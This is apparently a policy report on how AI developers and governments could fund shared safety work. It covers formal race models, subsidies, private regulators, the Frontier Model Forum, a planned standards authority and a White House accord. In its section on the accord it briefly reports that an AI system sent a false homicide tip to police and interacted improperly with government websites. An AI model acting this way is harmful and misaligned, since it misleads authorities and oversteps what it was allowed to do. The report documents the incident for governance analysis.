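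Inspection by people who understand the work is possible but not yet routine. Many of the people who could judge a frontier model work for the developers, and others work for outside evaluators such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. INPO can borrow engineers from one utility to inspect another because utilities seldom have valuable secrets to protect from each other. An AI developer would not want a competitor's researchers to see its training methods, so an AI inspectorate would need its own permanent staff and restrictions on their moving to a rival developer. It would also have to test how models behave, because checking only that a developer has a safety policy would repeat the weakness of Responsible Care's audits.

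AI developers do not meet the condition that exclusion should harm the excluded company. A company can train and sell a model without belonging to any industry body, and no insurer can stop it by refusing cover. If it left a voluntary association, it would lose some goodwill and access to shared information, but these may be worth less to it than the dues it would save. Compulsory insurance, which Trout favours, would change this if insurers charged more to developers that refused inspection.

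The last condition is a state that will act if the industry's own body does not. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling, but one of its chairmen told Claims Journal that such a body would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation. The AI industry meets this condition only partly. No American agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the companies behind general-purpose models and to order a model off the market, but these powers enforce the Act's own rules, and a developer could follow all of those rules without paying anything towards shared infrastructure.

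A government could supply both missing conditions by requiring large developers to join a safety body and pay its fees, as several proposals to copy FINRA for AI would do. The body could easily enforce the fees from the first year, but enforcing safety standards would take longer because it would first need inspectors who can recognise an unsafe model.

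## What formal models predict for AI developers

Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of AI developers that must choose between safety and speed. In most of these models, safety means a firm's own precautions, such as testing an AI system for longer before release. The results therefore apply more directly to compliance duties than to contribution duties. The results are still relevant to shared infrastructure, because a free tool changes how much each developer spends on its own precautions.

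### The price of computing power

AI developers buy huge amounts of computing power, which a government could subsidise or tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that divide the computing power they buy between performance and safety. If a developer uses an amount *X* for performance and *Y* for safety, it achieves

performance *p* = *B* × *X*^*β* and safety *s* = *A* × *Y*^*α* / *p*^*θ*.

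Here *s* is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance. *A* and *B* measure how productive its safety and performance work are, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly the results of each grow with computing power. The key number, *θ*, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. In the main version, if any developer causes a disaster, all of them lose the prize and suffer further damage. Each developer takes its own safety precautions, which also protect its rivals.

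If the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes disaster less likely only when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, because doubling both *X* and *Y* multiplies *s* by 2^(*α* − *θβ*). Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster doubles all its computing power. That chance falls to 74% if *θ* is 2 and rises to 83% if *θ* is 0.5. A tax on computing power would therefore make disaster less likely if *θ* is 2 and more likely if *θ* is 0.5.

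A large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster as unlikely as the government wants. Its rivals can no longer compete, so it can stop worrying about performance and spend its subsidised computing power on safety. A smaller subsidy may make disaster more likely, because the developer still has serious rivals and uses some of the money to outperform them. The result assumes that a developer wants performance only to win. If it also profits from reaching a more powerful system sooner, it may keep rushing after its rivals have dropped out. The policy would also give one company control of the market.

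Subsidies that help a weaker developer catch up can reduce safety. When *θ* is high, a closer race leads both firms to neglect safety, so subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the laggard. When *θ* is very high, it is best to subsidise neither. When *θ* is low, helping the laggard can be the better policy, since a firm that falls far behind has more reason to neglect safety. A government that offers smaller developers cheap computing power to increase competition is therefore relying on *θ* being low.

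Subsidising the more cautious developer isn't reliably safe either. If one developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious developer is better than subsidising the rival. But if their beliefs differ only a little, subsidising the cautious developer may do more harm than giving the rival the same subsidy. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, which they note is not a mathematical proof.

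The model does not cover shared tools, but a common test suite would enter its formula as a larger *A* for every developer. Suppose *α* is 0.5, a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and the suite doubles the odds of avoiding it for any given amount of safety work. If the developer changed nothing else, its chance would rise to 89%. But if its performance and its rivals' choices stay the same, its most profitable response is to cut its own safety computing by 29%, which leaves the chance at 87%. In this example, the shared tool displaces some private effort but still delivers most of its benefit. More of that benefit would be lost if the developer also used the savings to race harder.

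### Subsidies that depend on safety

The same researchers later compared three more targeted policies: a discount on inputs to safety research, a subsidy on all spending for developers that an auditor certifies as meeting a safety threshold, and a penalty for developers that miss it. According to their summary, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, all three do more for safety than cheap computing power that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can do considerably more than the discount, at lower cost.

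One likely reason is that a discount on safety inputs also frees money for performance. A developer that spends $20m on safety computing and $80m on performance would save $10m from a 50% discount on safety computing, and could spend all of it on performance. Arbel's proposed tax credit has the same weakness. With a certified subsidy, by contrast, a developer that raced too hard would lose the whole payment.

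The auditor judges how safe a developer will be after it receives the subsidy, so the government does not have to guess which firms are responsible or risk funding a cautious firm that then becomes reckless. Developers may prefer a heavy penalty to a light one if only the heavy one stops their rivals from cutting corners. Similarly, all five developers in the common-fund game gain from a fine that binds everyone. Both the subsidy and the penalty require an auditor who can tell whether a developer has reached the threshold, and the model assumes that such an auditor exists.

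### Punishing and rewarding developers in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) presents another evolutionary model, in which two developers race for a large prize. A careful developer pays for safety measures in every round. A careless one pays nothing and moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *r* its product causes a disaster and it loses everything.

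If both developers are careful, they share the prize. If both are careless, they finish *s* times as soon but keep the prize only with probability 1 − *r*. When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, the pair therefore does better by being careful if *s* × (1 − *r*) is less than 1, or

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*.

Each developer faces a stronger temptation. A careful developer gets half the prize against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. A careless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, in both cases multiplied by *s* × (1 − *r*). If the two kinds of rival are equally common, being careful pays better only when

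*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

With *s* = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. In the range between them, which Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, developers would earn more if all were careful, but carelessness spreads. Matching a rival's last move, a strategy that sustains cooperation in many repeated games, makes no difference here.

In the model, a careful developer can punish a careless one by slowing it down, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, but this also slows the punisher. If the punishment stops both developers, careful behaviour wins throughout the dilemma zone, because a careless developer can no longer reach the prize. But punishment can spread careful behaviour even when the risk is below 33%, where developers earn more by moving fast. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Careful developers can also reward each other by sharing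 knowledge or staff. In several scenarios, this speeds up development while keeping it safe, without causing over-regulation.

The worry about over-regulation depends on the assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that caused it. At a 20% risk, two careless developers earn 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as much per month as two careful ones. That advantage would disappear if each disaster also did public harm worth more than two-thirds of the prize. The assumption matters even more when carelessness saves a lot of time. With *s* = 4, the first threshold is 75%, so under the formula, stopping developers from accepting a 70% chance of disaster would be over-regulation.

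*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) puts human players in a newer version of a similar race. Under its payoffs, if players must choose once between always and never being careful, the only equilibrium is for both to be careless when the risk of disaster is below 51.5%, and for both to be careful when it is above 92.1%. Between those levels, each player does best by doing what they expect the other to do. In that middle range, a government might not need to change the payoffs, since a believable promise to be careful from each developer would be enough.

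### Sanctions for broken promises

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, extended the race model by letting the two developers agree to be careful before the race starts. The agreement takes effect only if both sign, and only a developer that signs and then cheats faces punishment, either by the other developer or by an outside institution.

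When the risk is low, most developers decline to sign the agreement and openly move fast. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful developers sign, keep their word and punish cheats. At higher risks, developers are careful even without an agreement. General sanctions could match these outcomes only if the regulator knew how dangerous the technology was and how much time carelessness saved. Regulators usually don't know this until the technology is in wide use.

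A developer could avoid punishment by never signing, but it could not then exploit a careful rival, because developers that keep their agreements skip precautions when competing with anyone who refuses to sign. The firm that stays out gets only what two careless developers get, which in the dilemma zone is worse than what two careful ones get. This would be uncomfortable as a real policy, since responsible developers would have to threaten to drop their own precautions.

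The scheme also requires a punishment that slows the punisher much less than the cheat. It works well when slowing a cheat by one unit slows the punisher by 0.3. When the punisher also slows by a full unit, some developers sign and then cheat. Voluntary agreements also cannot protect outsiders. If both developers profit from carelessness while the public bears the damage, neither has a reason to sign. Sanctions tied to promises are therefore best suited to risks that mostly threaten the developers themselves.

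Several later models add users and regulators to the race. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators may be strict or lenient, and strict ones bear a cost but gain when they catch a developer breaking the rules. *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who deal with the same developer repeatedly. In that model, stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive in the long run, but unsafe developers can survive or even dominate if enforcement is weak. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) tested 64 starting mixes of behaviour among AI companies, users and regulators. When rewards and punishments were weak, all 64 ended in the same uncooperative outcome. All three models concern rules for a developer's own products, not payments towards shared tools.

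### How to pay private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators to check compliance. They hoped competition among these regulators would produce better inspection methods. If those methods spread through the industry, they would be shared safety infrastructure, so this is one of the few models in which an incentive could pay for such infrastructure.

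*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how the government should pay the regulators. Each regulator chooses whether to invest in good inspection. In the main example, if we express amounts in millions of dollars, good inspection costs a regulator an extra $1m and gives it a 60% chance of catching a careless developer. A regulator that doesn't invest catches nobody. Once caught, a developer must slow to half the speed of a careful one. Developers see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be careful.

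The government can pay a bounty of $1.2m for catching careless developers. Or it can pay every regulator $1.2m and take the money back from any that fails to catch them. A regulator's profit is then:

| How developers behave | Bounty, good inspection | Bounty, no inspection | Withdrawable payment, good inspection | Withdrawable payment, no inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −$1m | $0 | $0.2m | $1.2m |
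| Always careless | −$0.28m | $0 | −$0.57m | $0 |
| Careful only if inspection is good | −$1m | $0 | $0.2m | $0 |

The bounty fails because good inspection deters the behaviour that earns the bounty. Raising the bounty to $2m would make it profitable to inspect developers that are always careless, but a regulator would still lose its $1m if developers adapt. Regulators therefore stop investing, and developers become careless again. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty, like letting an enforcement office keep the fines it collects, would tempt regulators to invent violations.

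With the withdrawable payment, regulators profit from good inspection when it makes developers careful. For this to hold, the payment must exceed the extra cost of inspecting well, divided by 1 − *q*², where *q* is the chance that a poor regulator catches a careless developer anyway. The minimum is $1m when a poor regulator catches nobody and $1.33m when it catches half. If developers are careful whatever happens, a regulator still earns $1m more by not inspecting (first row of the table), so some regulators become complacent and carelessness returns for a time.

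In Bova and colleagues' model, a 60% detection rate came closest to making developers careful only where care was worthwhile. A government agency with the same detection rate as private regulators deterred carelessness throughout the dilemma zone but caused much more over-regulation. Private regulators caused less because they stopped investing wherever inspection could not change developers' behaviour.

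This advantage again depends on who suffers from a disaster. When Bova and colleagues included large harms to outsiders in their model, over-regulation was no longer an important concern, so there was less reason to prefer private regulators. The government also needs its own inspectors, because it can withdraw a payment only if it discovers what the private regulator missed.

### A model provider and its customers

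In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studied developers that sell access to their models. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the travel agency bears the cost. The provider can add safety training, a shared good that benefits all the firms using its model, while each firm can add training that benefits only itself.

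The provider under-invests because its customers keep part of the gain. Suppose each of five firms pays $40 per safety-training example, while the provider pays $1. The provider's examples are less relevant, so *n* of them replace only √*n* of each firm's own. If the provider collects 10,000 examples for $10,000, it saves each firm the cost of 100 examples, or $4,000, for a total of $20,000. The net gain is largest at this number. But if the provider can collect only half the saving through higher fees, its profit is highest at 2,500 examples.

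| Policy | Provider's examples | Provider's gain | Customers' total gain | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Minimum of 10,000 examples | 10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 50% subsidy to the provider | 10,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

The public pays only to enforce the minimum standard, but the standard takes away the provider's profit from safety work. Under a stricter standard, the provider would lose money on that work, and Tsoy warns that an excessive one could drive it out of the market. The subsidy leaves everyone in the industry better off at public expense. The five customers would gain as a group if they paid the provider to do more safety work, but each negotiates its own fee and has no reason to pay for the others' benefit.

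In this example, neither policy makes the travel agencies' chatbots safer. Each agency collects 50 fewer examples of its own as the provider adds more, another case of complete crowding out, so the policies only make the same level of safety cheaper. To raise the final level of safety, the government would have to subsidise the customers' own safety work, set a higher minimum for the finished product, or increase the fines for accidents. A subsidy to the provider raises the final level only when the provider already does so much safety work that its customers do none.

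Tsoy also finds that competition generally leads the customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from its competitors. The result applies to everyday errors that firms can reduce with more training data. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes the government can enforce its rules perfectly.

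In an earlier supply-chain model, presented in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its AI both invest in safety. A weak minimum safety standard for the specialist can lead the general-purpose developer to cut its investment, leaving the product less safe than with no rule. A well-chosen minimum can make both firms more profitable and the product safer, because each can count on the other to invest. Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the earlier result to that model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. A regulator can't yet know which model is closer to its market.

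### Where extra safety computing should come from

A developer forced by a rule to do more safety research must take computing power from something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked whether a single developer should take it from customers or from research on more capable models. The setting is a future "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety research builds knowledge that lowers the danger at every later stage.

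The numbers come from a calibration, in which Gan chose values for the model's inputs and calculated the results. The developer starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Gan took an 18-month takeoff and a 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Neither figure is a measurement, so Gan also reports results for a 25% chance of catastrophe.

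In Gan's model, if customers accept an 11.5% loss of service over the takeoff period, a constant share of about 15% of computing power can go to safety. This nearly triples the computing power for safety but raises the rate of learning by only 36%, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that half of the original learning needs no dedicated computing power. Doing more of the safety work early protects more of the period, and with that timing the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case.

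Taking the computing power from capability research has an extra safety benefit, because slower progress leaves more time to learn before each new level of danger. But customers also wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will release when the takeoff ends. Gan compares the two sources by the reduction in danger per unit of service that customers lose. Taking from customers scores 0.084. Taking from research scores 0.062 if customers could use all the released computing power, and 0.111 if they could use none of it. The scores are equal if customers would receive 63.5% of the total after the takeoff.

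Anthropic's accounts already give reason to doubt the starting assumption. Gan notes that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in 2026 went to something other than paying customers. The answer changes once capability research takes more than about 64%, so on those figures research would be the cheaper source even if customers could use everything it freed up.

This model leaves out rival developers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes them and holds each developer's safety research fixed, so developers choose only how fast to go. Three racing developers finish the takeoff in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69 months. The calculated chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and 4.1% under the rule. If a government instead required every developer to put 25% of its computing power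 into safety but did not regulate their speed, the chance would be 53.6%.

In Gan's model, a developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. An agreement to audit safety, such as the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race if it left each developer free to choose its speed. Part of this result comes from the calibration, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing developers would choose to put half of their computing power into research, and did not observe how much a faster developer gains.

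*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful about companies left to themselves. In its model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to advance, and danger grows as their capabilities exceed a safety threshold that rises over time. Equally capable firms both pause when they are slightly above the threshold, but race when they are far above it. Faster safety progress makes pausing more likely, which is an argument for funding shared research even if that funding does nothing else to restrain competition. However, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves almost as fast as capabilities can.

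### Common findings and missing measurements

The models give little support to unconditional help for developers. Money or computing power makes the industry safer more reliably when developers must show a result to receive it. Half-measures are risky in several models, although weak standards do no harm in Tsoy's. A rule or agreement that binds all competitors works better than restraint by one firm, because the others can take advantage of a firm that slows down alone.

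Almost every recommendation also requires someone who can tell careful developers from careless ones. Jensen and colleagues' certified subsidy needs a reliable auditor, promises need someone who can detect when they are broken, and the government in Bova and colleagues' model has to find what its regulators missed. This ability can be assumed in a model, but a real regulator has to build it, so better evaluation tools are a sensible early use of public money, whichever incentive the government later chooses.

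The size and sometimes the direction of the effects depend on quantities that nobody has measured for advanced AI:

| Quantity | Value used | Origin of the value |
|---|---|---|
| How much harder safety becomes as performance improves | A range of values | Jensen and colleagues' assumption |
| Speed gained by skipping precautions | 1.5 times in the main examples | Han and colleagues' assumption |
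| Chance that a good inspector catches a careless developer | 60% | Bova and colleagues' assumption |
| Share of the gain from safety that a provider keeps | Left open | Tsoy's bargaining model |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% or 25% | Judgements, not data |
| How much a faster developer improves its chance of winning | One fitted value | Gan's choice to match an assumed research share |

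There is little evidence on the first quantity. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they got larger. But whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests is weak evidence of how hard it would be to prevent a disaster with a much stronger system.

The most useful missing number for shared infrastructure is how much of its own safety work a developer drops when it gets a good tool for free. The developer drops 29% in the example based on Jensen and colleagues' formula, while customers in Tsoy's model cut their own safety work by exactly the amount the provider adds. Researchers could estimate the real figure by comparing developers' spending on in-house testing before and after they adopt a free test suite. According to Gan, Anthropic has disclosed that safety took about 6% of its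 research computing in one week of 2026, but data from a single week can't show whether that share changed.

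## How AI developers organise and pay for joint safety work

Six leading developers already share some safety work through one organisation, and three of them are planning a second. A slightly different group of six companies has also made commitments to the White House about the safety of their own models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director named the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The Forum is a non-profit that does not lobby, according to its *Our mission*. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board.

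The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* criteria require a company to show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The criteria define a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models carry serious risks, publish guidelines for managing those risks, support outside research, and have a safety review that can delay a release. It must take part in the Forum's activities and help pay for its safety work for at least three years.

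The three-year payment is a contribution duty and the safety review is a compliance duty, but the membership criteria set no penalty for breaching either. The other members could presumably ask a company that stopped paying to leave. A developer that never joins loses little, because most of what the Forum produces is free. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, on subjects such as how to measure the computing power used to train a model and how outside assessors should examine one. Non-members such as Elon Musk's company xAI can read all of them.

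Meserole told the subcommittee that the Forum had allocated more than $10m to security research and evaluations. That is about the announced size of the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum administers. Even if the Forum's six members had paid all of it, each would have contributed an average of roughly $600,000 a year over nearly three years.

### A private channel for warnings

In March 2025 all of the Forum's members signed an agreement on exchanging sensitive information. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds:

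- Flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
- Threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it.
- Capabilities of concern, such as skills that would help someone build a biological weapon.

Only members receive this information, which makes it a club good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine purposes for which members may use it, including testing models, detecting attacks and repairing their own systems. These limits should make companies more willing to share, because rivals are not allowed to use a warning to build a more capable product.

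The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reported that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used this material to develop datasets for testing how models respond to biology and computer security requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous work. The update gave no figures for how much each company had shared. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had already found it unclear how the sharing agreement was implemented and used. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether all six members contribute or a few supply most of the material.

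The agreement lets members share information but does not require them to. Suppose each of the six members finds one serious flaw a year. Reporting it costs the finder $1m, mostly in staff time and embarrassment, and saves each of the other five $2m. If everyone reports, each member gains 5 × $2m − $1m = $9m. A member that reads the others' reports and keeps its own discovery secret gains $10m.

Expulsion would be a strong deterrent here, because the silent member would risk $10m to save $1m. If the others detect its silence with probability *p* and cut it off before it benefits, its expected benefit is (1 − *p*) × $10m. When *p* exceeds 10%, that is less than the $9m it would net by spending the $1m. The Forum has not announced an expulsion rule of this kind.

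The Forum argues that companies will share less if they fear regulators' penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. It therefore wants to keep its voluntary channel separate from compulsory reporting of serious incidents to public authorities. This is a good argument against punishing a company for what it discloses, since companies could avoid punishment by staying silent, but it is a weaker argument against expelling a company that discloses nothing.

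The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members. Warnings would then reach more of the companies that need them, but a developer that can get the warnings without joining would have less reason to pay the fees.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal for a testing body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States create an organisation, modelled on FINRA, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as writing that the organisation's funding would "likely mostly come from industry". It would have to be enough to attract first-rate specialists and pay for large-scale computing power. Hassabis wanted American government backing and thought the body could be either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory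 organisation, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

The way the industry paid would matter as much as the amount. Suppose the body spends $100m a year developing tests and $10m testing each of ten models. A fee of $10m per model would cover only the testing, so somebody else would have to pay for the development. A fee of $20m would cover both. If testing is voluntary, however, a developer that skips it saves $20m, including its $10m share of the development cost, and can still learn from any methods the body publishes.

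If the law required developers to have each new model tested before release, the testing body's fee would work like a levy to fund shared infrastructure, because no developer could sell a new model without paying it. Without such a law, the body would depend on the goodwill of the companies it tested.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes the three as exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference the same day that he wanted the industry to coordinate so that it had enough time to develop AI safely.

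The more specific details come from unnamed people. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) gives the group's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but notes that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified the report.

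A fuller account of the same report, for a Chinese financial news site, is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It gives the authority four main tasks:

- Supporting outside organisations that test models before release.
- Setting rules on how developers report safety and security incidents.
- Turning developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- Accrediting independent auditors.

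All four would produce shared safety infrastructure, so a developer that paid dues to the authority would contribute to a common good. Developers would have a separate duty to follow the authority's standards.

The working group had not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to keep up. A second testing organisation would add capacity, but it could also repeat CAISI's work at the industry's expense unless the two agreed on who tests what.

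Membership was just as uncertain. The authority would write its own benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, were not expected to be in the first round, though the standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan points out that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers. Its dues are also unclear. As far as public reports show, the companies had not launched the authority by early December 2026.

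The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. According to 李's account of the unnamed sources, the White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved. If this is right, the authority will start without a law that requires firms to join or a public regulator that backs its penalties, the two things that made FINRA effective.

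### The White House accord

In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, sets out a four-point plan built around independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It is voluntary and also covers oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories include Nvidia and xAI, which are not members of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon and Microsoft, which are.

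On 3 December the White House met the companies, listing SpaceX in place of xAI, and announced dates for carrying out the accord. CNA carried the details:

| Date | What each company is to do | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | "Agreed" |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls, including ones that stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly | "Agreed" |
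| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "Committed" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

Under these compliance duties, each company examines its own models and pays its own auditor, and none of the commitments involves paying into a common fund. Missing a deadline carries no legal penalty. In *United States*, Tam treats the accord as a voluntary safeguard and notes that bills in Congress to require independent audits and incident reports have not become law. California and some other states have binding rules, but these are state laws that apply regardless of what a company promised the White House.

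Each company hires the auditor that judges it, a weakness that probably limited Responsible Care's certification. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and rates developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six, though Rost acknowledges that the comparison rests on one person's judgement. Rost uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's test of accountability, which requires that somebody can observe an organisation's conduct, demand an explanation and impose consequences. Under the accord, the auditor can observe and the board committee can demand explanations, but outsiders can impose consequences only by criticising the company in public.

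Federal officials have since taken a firmer line on incidents. Anthropic disclosed in October that its AI had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police and had interacted improperly with government websites. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the White House responded that companies must report security incidents and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". This is also a demand for compliance, and it would not fund a shared incident database.

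The accord could still increase demand for shared tools, because six auditors will need good tests. Suppose a set of tests costs $30m to develop and $2m to use in each company's audit. Six auditors that each developed their own set would spend 6 × $32m = $192m. If they shared one set, the total would be $30m + 6 × $2m = $42m, or $7m per company. The companies could save the same amount by all hiring one auditor, which would spread the $30m over its six clients, but a mistake in its tests would then affect all six audits.

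The industry has also backed looser statements. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which developers and companies that deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. Executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

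### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company, whether or not others did the same. Sam Altman then said that OpenAI would match the promise.

An evaluator working inside a developer can watch a model's training and internal use, whereas an outsider given the finished model for a week sees only how it behaves in tests. But either company can drop the promise whenever it chooses, and the two have no common membership, fund or penalty for this purpose. The evaluators' work, like METR's testing, becomes shared infrastructure only if they can publish methods that others can use, but a developer will want to keep much of what they learn confidential.

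Neither promise, as reported, came with a plan for paying the evaluators. The simplest arrangement is for each developer to pay its own evaluators. Suppose a developer pays an evaluation firm $5m a year for a team of ten, and the firm's total income is $20m. If the developer responded to a harsh report by not renewing the contract, the firm would lose a quarter of its income.

A common fund would make evaluators more independent of the developers they examine. If five developers each paid $5m into a fund that assigned evaluators to all of them, a developer that stopped paying would reduce the fund from $25m to $20m. With the loss spread evenly, the team evaluating that developer would lose only $1m of its $5m budget. But this gives the developer a new reason to stop paying, because it would save $5m and still receive $4m worth of evaluation. A common fund protects evaluators best but is also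 the easiest arrangement to free ride on, so it would need compulsory dues.

Anthropic has also proposed making outside evaluation compulsory. It gave members of Congress an early draft of a bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models. If they found an imminent danger of a kind the bill lists, they would have to report it within 72 hours. The bill is one of several competing proposals.

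### The charge that safety bodies protect large firms

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs rules but objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

A safety body could favour its founders without any member intending it. If certification costs $5m, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50bn and 25% for a start-up with $20m. The content of a standard can matter even more. A rule to monitor what customers do with a model is easy to follow for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but impossible for one that lets people download it, however safe the model is. Some people in the industry also fear that the planned authority will keep open-model developers from helping to write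 the standards, according to 李.

Supporters reply that the rules target the most powerful systems and would mostly exempt small companies. Hassabis proposed testing only those systems. The framework behind Anthropic's bill covers developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research.

The exemption mostly resolves the complaint about cost, but not Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, because a start-up that grows past the threshold will have to follow standards that its larger rivals drafted. Large customers might also insist on certified models before then. An exemption based on money could let a small company release a dangerous model that it had built cheaply. The planned authority would reportedly base coverage on capability, which avoids this gap but could bring in small companies that Anthropic's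 thresholds would leave out.

Much therefore depends on who can overrule the founders. FINRA's largest members cannot write rules against smaller ones on their own, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve FINRA's rules. Hassabis's original proposal, with its government backing, could have had a similar check. The version that three companies reportedly plan to launch alone would have no such check, so Gomez's objection applies more strongly to it. Reserving seats for smaller developers and independent researchers would help, particularly if the authority paid them to attend.

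Other critics think industry bodies are too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders, also quoted by CNA, called for binding international rules instead of voluntary industry standards. The two criticisms are compatible, because a body without legal powers may be unable to restrain its largest members but still disadvantage smaller companies if customers treat its approval as a requirement.

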